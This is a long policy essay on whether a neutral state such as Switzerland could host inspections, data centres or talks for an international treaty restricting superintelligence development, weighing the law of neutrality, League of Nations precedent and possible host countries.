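1. The law of neutrality binds a state only while other states are fighting, and the state offers its help in peacetime.
2. An agreement on AI is not a military alliance.
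3. The state offers its help to all sides on equal terms.
4. The help does not feed coercion, so nobody uses it to force a government to give up its chips or its research.

The two points of law hold up against most objections. Equal terms and the absence of coercion are harder to show because they depend on what the parties do with the help, and the 2025 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would allow them a wide range of actions.

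### What the 2025 draft allows against violators

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the Executive Council can demand extra monitoring, order a party to give up hardware or call for sanctions. Outside emergencies, a party that wants to go further should first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. After that, article XII allows "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, the interception or seizure of chip clusters, and military attacks that disable or destroy AI hardware.

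A single party may decide on its own to act, but only if it has "credible evidence" that a state, whether or not it has joined the agreement, is trying to build superintelligence or is about to. The acting party must publish its reasons and stop once the threat has gone, and it may not annex territory or set out to change a government. The Executive Council reviews the action only afterwards. Since the Council works by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against its own strike.

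The definition of a target is broad, since any AI development that exceeds the training limits without the technical body's approval counts as an attempt to build superintelligence. In 2025 Swiss universities released Apertus, a language model with 70 billion weights, which they had trained on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At the usual estimate of six operations per weight per token, the training took 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about six times the draft's limit. If Switzerland hosted the inspectorate without joining the agreement and then trained a successor to Apertus, article XII would on its face let any party act against it, although a party is unlikely to bomb a supercomputer over a university language model.

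Under Article X, the parties' intelligence services send the evidence they find to the technical body, and the draft encourages them to help one another look for dangerous AI work in countries that have not joined. The technical body must then give the United States and China everything it receives or produces, including inspection results, without filtering. Scher and colleagues expect both powers to insist on judging compliance for themselves. Neither article prevents a government from using an inspection report to choose targets.

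If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a companion draft on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has nearly the same article on protective actions. It differs on several points that matter to a neutral helper:

| Question | 2025 draft | Companion draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who governs? | The United States and China at first, by consensus | Fifteen states, mostly by majority vote |
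| Who approves a challenge inspection? | Both powers | A majority of the fifteen |
| Who sees data on declared training runs? | The technical body, the United States and China | The new agency alone, unless it finds a violation. All parties then get enough to judge for themselves |
| Who reviews a protective action? | The Executive Council, by consensus | The council, by majority, with a report to all the parties |

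The companion draft has more careful rules on data but is stricter toward non-parties. It sets a presumption against any sale of AI chips to non-parties, and it allows only parties to own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. It places the first review conference in Geneva but leaves open whether Switzerland would be a party.

### Help that continues into a war

A permanently neutral state cannot assume that its help is compatible with neutrality just because it began in peacetime, since the help may still be running when a war starts. The usual solution is a suspension clause like those Switzerland includes in its military cooperation agreements.

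It may be hard to tell when to use the clause. A missile strike by one state on another's data centre would start an armed conflict whatever the parties called it. In Article XII the parties agree not to construe a proper protective action as aggression, but that promise doesn't bind the country under attack, and whether a conflict exists depends on the facts. Sabotage by computer is less clear. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the program with which the United States and Israel reportedly wrecked Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and neutral governments do not seem to have treated that as the start of a war. A host could therefore go on serving a government for months while that government attacked someone else's computers. The clause should name its triggers, including any sabotage or seizure under the agreement, so that the host can act without waiting for legal agreement that a war exists.

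### Whether the agreement is an alliance

The members of a military alliance promise to defend one another. Article XII permits its parties to act but does not require them to, so a state could belong to the agreement without ever having to provide troops. Critics could still point out that the article calls superintelligence anywhere a threat to all parties and invokes article 51 of the UN Charter, the self-defence provision that is also the legal basis of NATO's mutual guarantee.

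Other clauses would be a bigger problem for a neutral state that joined. Parties to the 2025 draft promise not to answer a protective action with reprisals or sanctions, so a neutral state would be agreeing in advance to excuse one side of a future war. Under the companion draft, each party must "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures against dangerous development in non-party states. If American bombers needed to cross Swiss airspace to reach a data centre in such a state, Switzerland would have to let them through under the treaty, even though its neutrality would require it to impede them.

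Neither promise binds a non-signatory, so the claim that the agreement isn't an alliance is stronger for an outside helper than for a neutral member. The outsider also stays free to call a strike illegal, and may well want to, because the right to self-defence before any attack is much disputed. When Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defence, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack.

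### Equal terms for whom

A host could treat the United States and China equally without much trouble, since both would sit on the Executive Council and receive the same data. But the two won't always be on opposing sides. They might act together against a Gulf state that is training a large model outside the agreement, and that state would receive none of the data. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, presented an earlier version of the draft and asked what its members should be willing to do about a country that decides not to join. A neutral state's claim to treat everyone alike depends heavily on the answer.

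The host could partly correct the imbalance by serving the accused as well. Article XI gives a party that faces a complaint 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself, but it has no such step for non-parties. A neutral government could offer them a room in Geneva, a look at the evidence and the same five days to reply. If the two powers refuse to show the evidence for fear of exposing their spies, the host should stop describing its service as open to all sides.

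### How closely the help leads to force

Any inspection can lead to coercion, since a government that learns of a violation may impose sanctions. But few people object to Austria calling itself neutral while it hosts the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), so this possibility alone does not seem enough to compromise a helper's neutrality. A more sensible test seems to be how directly the help contributes to force and whether the neutral state had any part in the decision to use it. Providing a conference hall contributes very little, because the parties could have met anywhere, but a neutral team's record of which rooms hold the chips could give a military planner the information needed for an attack.

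Scher and colleagues mention one option that would clearly be incompatible with neutrality, although their draft does not adopt it. Rivals could move important AI infrastructure to third countries, where somebody could confiscate or destroy it if its owner left the agreement. A host that confiscated the chips would be punishing one great power on behalf of another, and if it let the other power's agents in to destroy them, it would be hosting an attack. A neutral state could store the chips and let each owner hold the means to disable its own, but then the arrangement would no longer deter anyone from leaving.

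### Switzerland in the League of Nations

The closest historical test is the League of Nations, which Switzerland joined and hosted. Article 16 of the League's Covenant required members to cut off trade and finance with a state that went to war in breach of its promises, and to let forces acting for the League cross their territory. Switzerland wanted to join but couldn't promise to let those forces through.

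The League's Council made an exception for Switzerland in a declaration on 13 February 1920. Switzerland agreed to join economic and financial measures. In return, it did not have to take part in military action, admit foreign troops or allow "the preparation of military operations within her territory". *Assistance to Publication* (1938), a set of notes published by the American Society of International Law, includes the declaration's text. Swiss voters approved membership by 416,870 to 323,719, but the cantons split 11½ to 10½, and 94 votes cast the other way would have defeated it.

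The first dispute came within a year. The League wanted to send small contingents to keep order in Vilna, a city that Poland and Lithuania both claimed, while its inhabitants voted on their future. Switzerland refused to let them use its railways, in case Soviet Russia attacked Vilna during the vote. The 1920 declaration plainly covered this refusal, but Switzerland was still criticised for it. The Spectator reported that Léon Bourgeois, a French statesman, said the refusal had done the League "great moral harm". A reader who defended the Swiss in The Spectator (1921) quoted the magazine's comment that this idea of neutrality seemed inconsistent with keeping the League's headquarters in Switzerland.

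Economic sanctions caused more trouble. After Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935, the League proposed to ban arms exports to Italy, cut off credit, stop buying Italian goods and withhold certain key products. *Die Neutralität der Schweiz und die Durchführung der Sanktionen* (1936), a German account that reprints the debates, shows how Switzerland responded to each measure:

- It accepted the financial measures and the ban on exporting key products.
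- It banned arms exports to Italy and to Ethiopia, arguing that article 9 of Hague V required equal treatment.
- It rejected a full ban on Italian imports. Giuseppe Motta, the foreign minister, pointed out that 35,000 of the 160,000 people in the canton of Ticino were Italian subjects. Another Swiss delegate warned that 10,000 Swiss workers would lose their jobs.
- It offered instead to pay for Italian goods only with Swiss goods, so that Italy would earn no foreign currency for its war, and to keep the trade from growing beyond its existing volume.

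The arms ban applied equally to Italy, the aggressor, which had its own arms factories, and to Ethiopia, its victim, which had almost none. France rejected the Swiss legal argument as contrary to the Covenant and the 1920 declaration, and warned that the same attitude could have very serious consequences in a European war because Switzerland was important for transit. Poland, Greece and Romania agreed. Motta stood by his reading of article 9. Italy had little reason to complain of an equal ban, but it was also under Swiss financial sanctions.

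By 1938 Switzerland wanted to end the arrangement. Motta told the League's Council in May that it "exposed her to all dangers", according to the newspaper report *The League Council*. Germany and Italy, two of Switzerland's three great neighbours, had left the League, so any sanctions were now likely to be aimed at a country on the Swiss border. On 14 May the Council agreed to stop asking Switzerland to take part in sanctions of any kind. Dodis' *Aide Mémoire* (1938) records that the British government had approved the change beforehand. The Otago Daily Times' *An Apostle of Peace* (1938) reported that the Soviet Union and China abstained.

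In the same resolution, Switzerland promised to go on giving the League the facilities it needed in Geneva. Hosting had proved easier to keep up than sanctions, which suggests that a neutral state could also host an AI agreement without joining in its sanctions. But other members wondered what they still owed a state that had given up some of its own obligations. The Soviet foreign minister, Maxim Litvinov, raised the question in the Council, and that July a British MP asked in Parliament whether members were now free of their own obligations to Switzerland over sanctions (Hansard, 1938). Hosting also had limits. In the summer of 1940, with German and Italian forces nearly all around Switzerland, the International Labour Organization moved from Geneva to Montreal, and part of the League's economic staff went to Princeton.

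*Assistance to Publication* is sceptical of the legal theory behind the 1920 arrangement, which holds that a neutral can apply sanctions without giving the target a right to strike back. In practice, the target's likely reaction is what matters. A far-sighted neutral aims "not so much to be in the right as to keep out of war". An AI host that relied on its four premises would face the same difficulty if the state under pressure didn't accept them.

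### Inspection data and a strike

Suppose the technical body has its head office in Geneva, and one of the smaller parties withdraws from the agreement. The draft requires a withdrawing country to give twelve months' notice and to remove or disable its large chip clusters. This country gives notice but keeps the chips. An American air strike then destroys its main data centre, and the planners of the strike turn out to have used floor plans and power diagrams from inspection reports.

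Switzerland has probably not broken the law of neutrality. There was no war when the data was passed on, the technical body rather than the Swiss government passed it on, and the host agreement denied Swiss officials access to the files. The answer would be different if American officers had picked the targets in the Geneva office and the Swiss government had known. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes letting another state use one's territory to commit aggression against a third state. Once the strike has started a war, new reports on the targeted country's hardware are hard to distinguish from military intelligence, so Switzerland would have to insist that the office stop sending them to Washington.

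Two cases suggest that the victim would blame the inspection agency. UNSCOM, the UN commission that disarmed Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, lost its access after American and British forces bombed the country in December 1998. Weeks later, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Iraq never let UNSCOM back in, and the UN replaced it with a body whose inspectors were UN employees, not experts on loan from governments. The board of the IAEA, which is based in Vienna, declared Iran in breach of its nuclear safeguards obligations on 12 June 2025, and Israel attacked Iran the next day. Iran accused the agency's head of preparing the ground for the attack and suspended cooperation with the agency, but it did not publicly blame Austria for hosting it.

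Scher and colleagues list both bombing campaigns among their precedents for protective actions, so a host can't dismiss this case as far-fetched. The record suggests that providing a building is fairly safe for a neutral state, but providing inspectors is much less so. If the planners' file contained a count signed by four Swiss officers, the victim would have a direct complaint against Switzerland, and other countries would hesitate to admit Swiss inspectors.

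### A shared data centre when its users go to war

If the United States and China went to war while a neutral country hosted the 10,000 chips they use to check each other's training runs, the Hague articles on communications would fit the site badly. Article 3 of Hague V, which covers military communications equipment, would not apply to a site that only checks training runs, though it might if one side began sending military work through the site.

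Article 8's exception for cables and wireless equipment may not cover a host's computers. In 1999 lawyers at the US Department of Defense argued that the exception applies to systems that relay messages, not to systems that generate information, such as reconnaissance satellites. On that reading, the exception would cover the cable to the data centre but not the chips, because they produce new results.

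The fullest modern guide is the Tallinn Manual 2.0 of 2017, in which a group of legal experts set out how they think existing law applies to cyber operations. It binds nobody, but governments consult it. Rules 150 to 153 carry the Hague duties over to networks:

- Belligerents may not attack computer infrastructure in neutral territory by cyber means, or conduct hostile cyber operations from it.
- A neutral state may not knowingly let them use infrastructure on its territory in this way.
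- If it fails to stop one side, the other may take the steps necessary to end the abuse, including cyber operations.

The experts thought that ordinary traffic over the public internet does not breach these rules, but they disagreed about whether cyber weapons that merely pass through a neutral country's network do.

The word "knowingly" is hard to apply to the shared site. The rivals accepted the site because they encrypted their files and kept the host's police out, but the same precautions stop the host from seeing what the chips are doing. If China claimed that the Americans were using the site to plan attacks, the host couldn't disprove it, and China might claim a right to disable the site. The host's safest course is to cut the outside connection and then the power, which it can do without reading any files.

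The parties would need time to erase their data before the host switches everything off. The host could give both sides the same 24 hours, which is how long Hague XIII normally lets a belligerent's warship stay in a neutral port. The League agreed on something comparable in advance for Radio-Nations, its wireless station near Geneva, which a Swiss company ran in normal times and the League could take over in an emergency. But in wartime it would be better if nobody could take over an AI site.

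The chips' owners may want them back during a war, but a neutral government may not supply war material to a belligerent, and AI chips could well count as war material by then. Returning half to each side would not help, because the ban applies even if both sides are supplied equally. The host should probably keep all the chips, switched off, until the war is over. An American company that had sent 5,000 chips abroad on the understanding that it still owned them would not like this, so the custody agreement has to include the rule from the start.

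### A request to join chip export controls

In the third case, the parties ask the host to stop selling chip-making equipment to a state that refuses to join. Switzerland does not make AI chips, but the Swiss company VAT is the leading manufacturer of the vacuum valves that chip factories use. Under the companion draft, Switzerland would also be a non-party and could expect to be refused whenever it tried to buy AI chips. The parties could promise it an exemption in return for joining the controls.

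In peacetime the law of neutrality allows Switzerland to accept, and the Swiss Federal Council considers participation in sanctions regimes compatible with neutrality. Accepting would still be risky as policy, because Switzerland would be helping to put pressure on a state whose delegates it hopes to host in Geneva. The exemption would make accepting look worse, since Switzerland would in effect be receiving it in return for taking part.

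If the target went to war with one of the parties, article 9 would apply. Assuming the valves count as useful to an army, a ban on sales to the target would have to cover its enemy too. If the enemy were the United States, Switzerland could no longer supply American chip factories either, which is the opposite of what the parties had asked for.

Switzerland's offer of 1935 suggests a compromise. Switzerland could let trade with the target continue at the level of previous years, so that nobody gained from Swiss neutrality, and stop the target from using Swiss territory to get around other countries' controls. It took much the same approach to Russia in 2014. The parties may find this too weak, since a steady supply of valves would help keep the target's factories running.

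The United States and China could also go through the UN Security Council, where both have permanent seats. If they agreed on controls, they would need seven other votes and no veto from Britain, France or Russia. A binding resolution would oblige Switzerland to comply as a UN member, and its government holds that neutrality does not apply to measures the Council orders. The host could then truthfully tell the target that it had no choice. Few arms agreements have had both main rivals on the Council and on the same side, so this route may be more realistic for AI than it sounds.

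### Which services survive sanctions and force

The table applies the four premises to each service. "Sanctions" means that parties are using economic pressure against a state under the agreement, and "armed force" means that a party has attacked that state.

| Service | Normal operation | Sanctions | Armed force |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Venue | Compatible. All sides can attend | Compatible, if the target's delegates still get visas | Compatible, if nobody plans operations there |
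| Technical site | Compatible. The rivals control it jointly | Doubtful. Its results may be the grounds for the sanctions | Incompatible while it runs. The host cannot tell what encrypted work it is doing |
| Money | Compatible, if it pays for meetings, research or the general budget | Doubtful. A gift can free other money for enforcement | Doubtful. It must pay only for work that serves both sides |
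| Inspection | Compatible. The team gives the same facts to both sides | Doubtful. Its readings become evidence against the target | Incompatible. New data on a belligerent's hardware is military intelligence |
| Liaison | Compatible. The messages belong to the rivals | Compatible. The target needs a channel more than ever | Compatible. Neutral states have long done this work in wartime |

Better clauses could improve several of the doubtful entries. A host or inspecting state could ask for these before it agreed to anything:

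- **A limit on the use of data.** The parties may use what they learn through the neutral state's services only to judge compliance, and not to choose targets. Nobody can make a general forget a floor plan, so the neutral team should also collect less. It can report the number of chips and the state of the seals without drawing a map. The rule in the companion draft that the agency keeps its training data to itself until it finds a violation would help too.
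- **A copy for the accused.** A state that faces sanctions because of the neutral state's findings receives those findings first and has five days to answer, whether or not it has joined the agreement.
- **A ban on military preparation.** The wording of 1920 would still serve, with cyber operations added.
- **Sanctions only by order of the Security Council.** The host doesn't join any others because of its role in the agreement, and the parties do not make that role depend on them.
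- **Protection for the host.** The parties promise not to take protective actions against facilities on its territory. To last, this promise must state that the parties cannot withdraw it without the host's consent, as article 37 of the Vienna Convention allows.
- **Suspension in wartime.** The host alone decides when a trigger has occurred. It gives both sides the same time to erase their data, then switches off the site and freezes whatever it holds in custody.

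The parties would probably resist the suspension clause most. It would stop the checks just when each side was most likely to suspect the other of a secret training run, and a war might be the worst time for either to race towards superintelligence. The host could make one exception and let a particular check go ahead if both belligerents ask for it in writing and both receive the result.

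## Whether the parties would accept a neutral helper

A state can follow every rule of neutrality and still have its help refused, as happened to Switzerland when it offered to represent Ukraine in Russia in 2022. The United States and China would have two more reasons to hesitate over a neutral helper for an AI agreement. A state outside the agreement is free to do what the agreement forbids. It also depends on one of the two rivals, usually the United States, for its AI chips and software, so the other may doubt that it can be impartial.

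### The outsider as a haven

The 2025 draft denies AI chips to non-parties, and the MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote it, explains why in a separate post. Few researchers can advance frontier AI, so the team worries that a country outside the agreement would gain a lot if even a handful moved there. A member could also cheat by secretly moving its banned research to a country where nobody inspects. Members would have to pay to monitor even a harmless outsider, and the team thinks this expense would discourage small countries from joining in the early years, when few members share it.

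Switzerland fits parts of this description uncomfortably well. It had more than 110 AI researchers and inventors per 100,000 inhabitants in 2025, the highest rate in the world, according to Swissinfo's *In AI arms race, Swiss neutrality is double-edged sword*. In a population of about nine million, that is roughly 10,000 people. Most of them presumably do work that the draft would not affect. But Zurich has Google's largest engineering centre outside the United States, and OpenAI and Anthropic have set up or expanded research there or elsewhere in Switzerland in less than two years.

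The MIRI team's remedy relies mainly on control of hardware. American companies design most AI chips, TSMC makes almost all of them in Taiwan, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits. If the countries in that supply chain belonged to the agreement, a country outside it could not make its own chips, and its existing chips would wear out or become obsolete. Members would also ban imports of AI services from non-parties and offer supervised computing to countries that joined.

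Under "do-not-assist" duties, members would forbid their citizens and firms to fund, host, teach or equip banned research anywhere, and a researcher who moved to a non-party to continue such work would risk arrest. Washington could use American law to stop Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from doing banned work in Zurich, whatever the Swiss government thought. A purely Swiss project would have trouble finding money. In Swissinfo's *Swiss AI is forging a different path from US and Chinese giants*, Charles-Henry Monchau, head of investments at SYZ Bank, says that Swiss start-ups usually manage to raise their first few million but not the hundreds of millions they need later. A state programme, or a rich investor from another non-party, is harder to rule out.

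If the parties deny a country chips for its hospitals because it stayed outside the treaty, its government has little reason to lend them its inspectors. The MIRI team accepts, however, that "partial adoption is not a deal-breaker", and it worries most about countries with very large numbers of chips. That leaves some room for a special arrangement with a small outsider that owns one large machine.

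How much of a threat that machine is depends on the training limit. Alps, the supercomputer in Lugano, could perform about 4 × 10^18 useful operations a second. At that speed it would need:

- for the 10^24 FLOP at which the 2025 draft bans training: 250,000 seconds, or about three days
- for 10^26 FLOP: 25 million seconds, or more than nine months

The second figure comes from *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher 2026), which proposes a treaty covering only models that are trained with at least 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP and are far more capable than earlier ones. Apertus, the Swiss language model, was trained with an amount of computing well above the draft's limit and far below Stauffacher's. Under Stauffacher's proposal, Switzerland could promise to obey the limit while giving up almost nothing. Under the draft, it would have to stop training its own large models or ask the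 technical body for an exemption, which either Washington or Beijing could veto.

### Promises short of joining

A state outside the treaty can try to reassure the parties by promising to follow some of the rules. For example, India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but all three have agreed to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect particular facilities.

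India got the most in return. Under a 2006 plan, it agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors, built or under construction, under IAEA safeguards. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates governments' controls on nuclear exports, let its members sell to India's civilian programme. An AI agreement could make a similar trade with Switzerland, supplying chips in exchange for inspection. It would face the same complaint as the India deal, that a state was getting the benefits of membership without its duties. Pakistan soon asked for an exemption like India's. If the parties made an exception for Switzerland, they could expect a Gulf state with many more chips to ask for one.

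A state can also bind itself by a public statement. Australia and New Zealand sued France in 1973 over its atmospheric nuclear tests in French Polynesia. France had never signed the 1963 treaty that bans such tests. While the cases were pending, the French president and his ministers said publicly that the 1974 series would be the last in the atmosphere. In *Nuclear Tests*, decided in December 1974, the International Court of Justice ruled by nine votes to six that these statements bound France and that it therefore had nothing left to decide. A unilateral promise has legal force if the state makes it publicly and intends to be bound, even if nobody accepts it or gives anything in return.

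Such a promise need not be in writing, unlike acceptance under article 35 of the Vienna Convention. Some of the French statements were made at press conferences. But courts don't find an intention to be bound in every remark. In 1986 a chamber of the International Court of Justice held that a comment by Mali's president to journalists created no obligation towards Burkina Faso, partly because the two countries could have made an ordinary agreement. The wording also limits what is promised. When France resumed underground tests in 1995, New Zealand tried to reopen its case, but the court refused because the 1974 judgment concerned only atmospheric tests.

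Suppose Switzerland wanted to reassure the parties to the 2025 draft. It could do so in three steps.

1. The government declares, in writing and to all states, that it will let nobody in Switzerland train a model above 10^24 FLOP, and that it regards this as a legal obligation.
2. It signs an agreement with the technical body that covers Alps. The text can borrow from article V of the draft, under which Scher and colleagues would have parties register the type, number, serial numbers and connections of their chips, update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any.
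3. The parties let companies sell Switzerland chips for as long as both promises hold.

The declaration needs an exit clause. Without one, Switzerland might find it harder to leave than a party to the draft, which can leave on twelve months' notice, because the court held in 1974 that France had not kept an arbitrary power to change its mind.

Whether Switzerland has in effect joined the treaty depends partly on how much of its territory the promises cover. An agreement on Alps alone would resemble India's arrangement, since another large cluster could open in Zurich the following year without being covered. The parties would probably want the list to include every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, including private ones. Switzerland would then be under the same limits and inspections as a member, but without a seat at the meetings where members discuss them.

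A neutral state can in effect join the agreement for its own AI while staying out of the draft's clauses on enforcement against others, which it has most trouble with. This looks like the best bargain available to both sides, since the parties mainly need to know that nobody is training a dangerous model on the neutral state's territory. They would not have its help with enforcement, but they could never have counted on that.

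The American side of the chip trade already allows partial commitment. Pax Silica is an American-led initiative to secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI. Its declaration doesn't appear to bind signatories as a treaty would, according to Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions*. Taiwan did not sign it, but in a joint statement with the United States, Taiwan's representatives endorsed it and said they intended to cooperate. Reports call Taiwan a "participating non-signatory". The parties to an AI agreement could create a similar category for neutral states, but with binding duties.

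### Dependence on chips and cloud services

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that divided the world into three groups for exports of advanced AI chips. Eighteen allies and partners could buy almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically nothing. Switzerland was in the large middle group, where each country had a quota of 790 million units of "total processing performance" for 2025 to 2027. One H100 counts as 15,824 units, so the quota came to about 50,000 H100s, or five machines the size of Alps. Companies could apply for permission to exceed it.

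The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before most of it was due to take effect. The quota therefore never constrained Switzerland in practice, but it showed how easily Washington could impose a limit. Swiss neutrality was probably not the reason for the quota. Ireland, which stays out of military alliances, was in the favoured group, while NATO members such as Poland and Portugal were in the middle group with Switzerland.

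Most of Switzerland's AI capacity depends on American suppliers. The Alps supercomputer uses Nvidia processors, and Swiss researchers used it to train Apertus, a model that users downloaded more than six million times in a year. Antoine Bosselut, one of the founders of Apertus, warned that the developers of ChatGPT, Claude or Chinese models could cut Switzerland off overnight, Swissinfo reported. Apertus gives the country some independence because anyone can download the weights and no foreign company can withdraw them, but the next version will need new chips.

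Lugano may soon look even less neutral to Beijing. IBM is supplying a quantum computer to the same supercomputing centre, and the American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin is paying for it as part of its deal to sell Switzerland F-35 fighters, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland Today*. The two companies plan to use the computer for navigation research. This doesn't breach the law of neutrality, but a Chinese official deciding whether to send encrypted test questions to Lugano would notice it.

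Storing an inspectorate's files with a cloud company could also expose them to foreign courts. In 2022 the Swiss federal administration signed contracts with four American cloud companies and one Chinese company, Alibaba. A 2018 US law lets American courts order American companies to hand over data they control, even if it is stored abroad. The host agreement would stop Swiss police from opening the inspectorate's files, but it would not bind American courts. The parties would have to give the files immunity under their own laws as well, or the inspectorate would have to run its own servers.

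Sanctions could also cut off a treaty body's services. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court itself. An AI inspector whose report angered the US government might reasonably worry about losing access to services in the same way.

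The United States also has economic leverage over Switzerland. In August 2025 it put a 39% tariff on most Swiss goods, and in November it agreed to cut the rate to 15% in a deal that included promises of Swiss investment in America. Nothing suggests that it would use tariffs to influence an inspection, but China would have to consider the possibility. Eleven days before the Swiss vote on neutrality, Ibrahim (2026), in *Caught between the US and China, can Switzerland stay neutral*, took up the broader question of whether a country that depends on both powers' technology can be neutral at all.

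That vote left the Swiss government free to keep deciding on sanctions case by case, as Xinhua reported. To Beijing, this means Switzerland might one day join American controls on chip-making equipment. Moscow had urged Swiss voters to approve the stricter rule, according to The Straits Times' *Swiss voters reject bid to enshrine stricter neutrality by big margin*. A power that expects to be sanctioned will usually prefer a neutral state whose constitution forbids sanctions.

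A neutral state's dependence on foreign technology is a much stronger objection to some jobs than to others. China would risk little by meeting in a Geneva conference hall that runs on Microsoft software, as long as its delegates bring their own computers. It would risk far more by using a shared data centre if the host can read what passes through it, or let others read it. China has good reason to check, because the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold rigged cipher machines to other governments.

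Switzerland's AI expertise makes it harder to trust than a country with no AI of its own, but better able to help. Inspectors who have trained a model as large as Apertus are more likely than diplomats to recognise false training records. Switzerland can also offer something to poorer countries that worry about losing access to AI, through the International Computation and AI Network, which it helped to launch in 2024 with universities and computing centres.

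### Six possible hosts

The table compares Switzerland with five states that might offer similar services.

| State | Legal status | Alliances and technology pacts | Source of chips | Hosting record | Own AI ambitions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switzerland | Permanently neutral, with great-power recognition since 1815 | No alliance. Joined a NATO ammunition-buying partnership in July 2026. Not in Pax Silica in June 2026 | Nvidia, in Alps (2024) | American–Chinese talks on AI (2024) and trade (2025) | Apertus (2025) |
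| Austria | Permanently neutral since 1955 | In the EU since 1995. The EU signed Pax Silica in June 2026 | Nvidia, in the MUSICA supercomputer (2025) | IAEA since 1957, talks on the Iran nuclear deal (2015) | An "AI factory" with EU backing (2025) |
| Singapore | Non-aligned since 1970, not neutral | American forces use its bases under a 1990 agreement, which runs to 2035. Pax Silica (December 2025) | Nvidia, which billed 18% of its sales there in its 2025 financial year but shipped under 2% there | Trump's meeting with Kim Jong Un (2018) | More than S$1 billion for AI research and talent by 2030 |
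| United Arab Emirates | Not neutral | "Major Defense Partner" of the United States (2024). Pax Silica (January 2026) | Nvidia, with American approval for up to 35,000 of its newest chips (November 2025) | UN climate summit (2023), AI summit due in 2028 | Falcon models (since 2023), plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus (2025) |
| Oman | Not neutral | Gulf Cooperation Council since 1981. American forces have used its bases since 1980. Not in Pax Silica in June 2026 | Advanced American chips need a US licence (since October 2023) | American–Iranian talks (2025 and 2026) | National AI programme (2024) |
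| Kazakhstan | Not neutral | In a defence pact with Russia since 1992. Pax Silica (June 2026) | Nvidia, in the Alem.cloud supercomputer (2025) | Iran talks (2013), IAEA fuel bank (stocked in 2019) | A ministry for AI (2025) |

Membership of Pax Silica is the clearest recent sign of alignment. Singapore was one of the seven original signatories, and there were 25 by August 2026, according to ITIF (2026), an American think tank. Computer Weekly's *UAE signs Pax Silica declaration to advance AI-era security* called it "a new kind of economic security alliance". Kazakhstan's entry, reported in Kemelova's *Kazakhstan Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative to Advance AI Economy* (2026), is striking because the country also has a defence pact with Russia. Austria is included only through the EU, for which the Commission signed, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*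 (2026). The list in Combs's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) includes neither Switzerland nor Oman.

A state that has signed the initiative could still be a useful host, since Washington might trust it more. But the initiative probably arose from American concern that a few countries, including China, control too much of the supply of minerals and chips, as Mondaq noted. Beijing could fairly object to having its chips held by a member.

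Neither China nor the United States appears to have said publicly which of the six states it would accept as host for checks on AI, and what they have said about the six gives limited guidance. China has signed partnerships with all six, including an "innovative strategic partnership" with Switzerland in 2016 and an "all-round high-quality future-oriented partnership" with Singapore in 2023. The United States has given the Emirates and Singapore special labels for security cooperation. According to a list from India's Ministry of External Affairs, Kazakhstan and the Emirates attended the first meeting of Trump's Board of Peace in February 2026 as members, while Austria and Oman attended as observers.

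In December 2023 the head of G42, the Emirates' main AI company, said it was phasing out Chinese hardware because it couldn't keep its American partners while also working with China. The Emirates have since obtained far more American chips, and China now seems unlikely to store its own equipment there. They would also be the most worrying haven of the six, because their planned campus is meant for the large-scale computing that an agreement would limit. A site there might not be safe either. According to Stauffacher, strikes on Gulf data centres in 2026 disrupted banking and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the fighting.

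Singapore has stayed more neutral in business. *Waarom AI-bedrijven massaal naar Singapore trekken*, an article on the Dutch technology site Dutchcowboys, reports that one company-registration firm in Singapore has helped about 50 Chinese AI companies set up since 2024. The best-known company to move there from China is Manus, which develops AI agents. Meta then agreed to buy it, and China's commerce ministry said in January 2026 that it would review the sale. Beijing evidently remains concerned about Chinese technology after a company moves to Singapore, and the MIRI team has the same worry about researchers who leave.

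Austria and Switzerland have the strongest case for hosting a permanent headquarters. Both have decades of experience with treaty bodies, and Austria already hosts the closest model, the IAEA. Switzerland has more freedom to decide for itself, but it also cooperates with NATO. It joined a NATO partnership for buying ammunition, with the right to withdraw if another member later goes to war, according to SRF's *Schweiz tritt Nato-Partnerschaft für Munitionsbeschaffung bei*. Oman would be a sensible choice for passing messages discreetly, but it has much less technical experience, so it would be a poor place for a data centre. Kazakhstan has a good record of holding nuclear fuel for others, but few people in Washington would want frontier model weights kept in a country that has a defence pact with Russia.

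None of the six has an independent supply of advanced chips. A host that had one would probably compete in frontier AI, and the parties would want it inside the agreement.

### Doing without a neutral state

Instead of using a neutral team, the parties might inspect each other, as rivals in two-party treaties nearly always have. Mutual inspection works better than a neutral team when inspectors must read training code or judge whether a new method is dangerous, because the United States and China each have experts who can do this, and each will trust its own experts' findings.

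The arrangement is less attractive for everyone else. The draft requires both powers to approve a monitored run, so a Brazilian company that wanted to train a medium-sized model would have to open its code to the two governments whose companies compete with it. Brazil would have no right to inspect those companies' code in return. A neutral team, or one from an international body, could check the Brazilian company and tell the two powers only what they needed to know.

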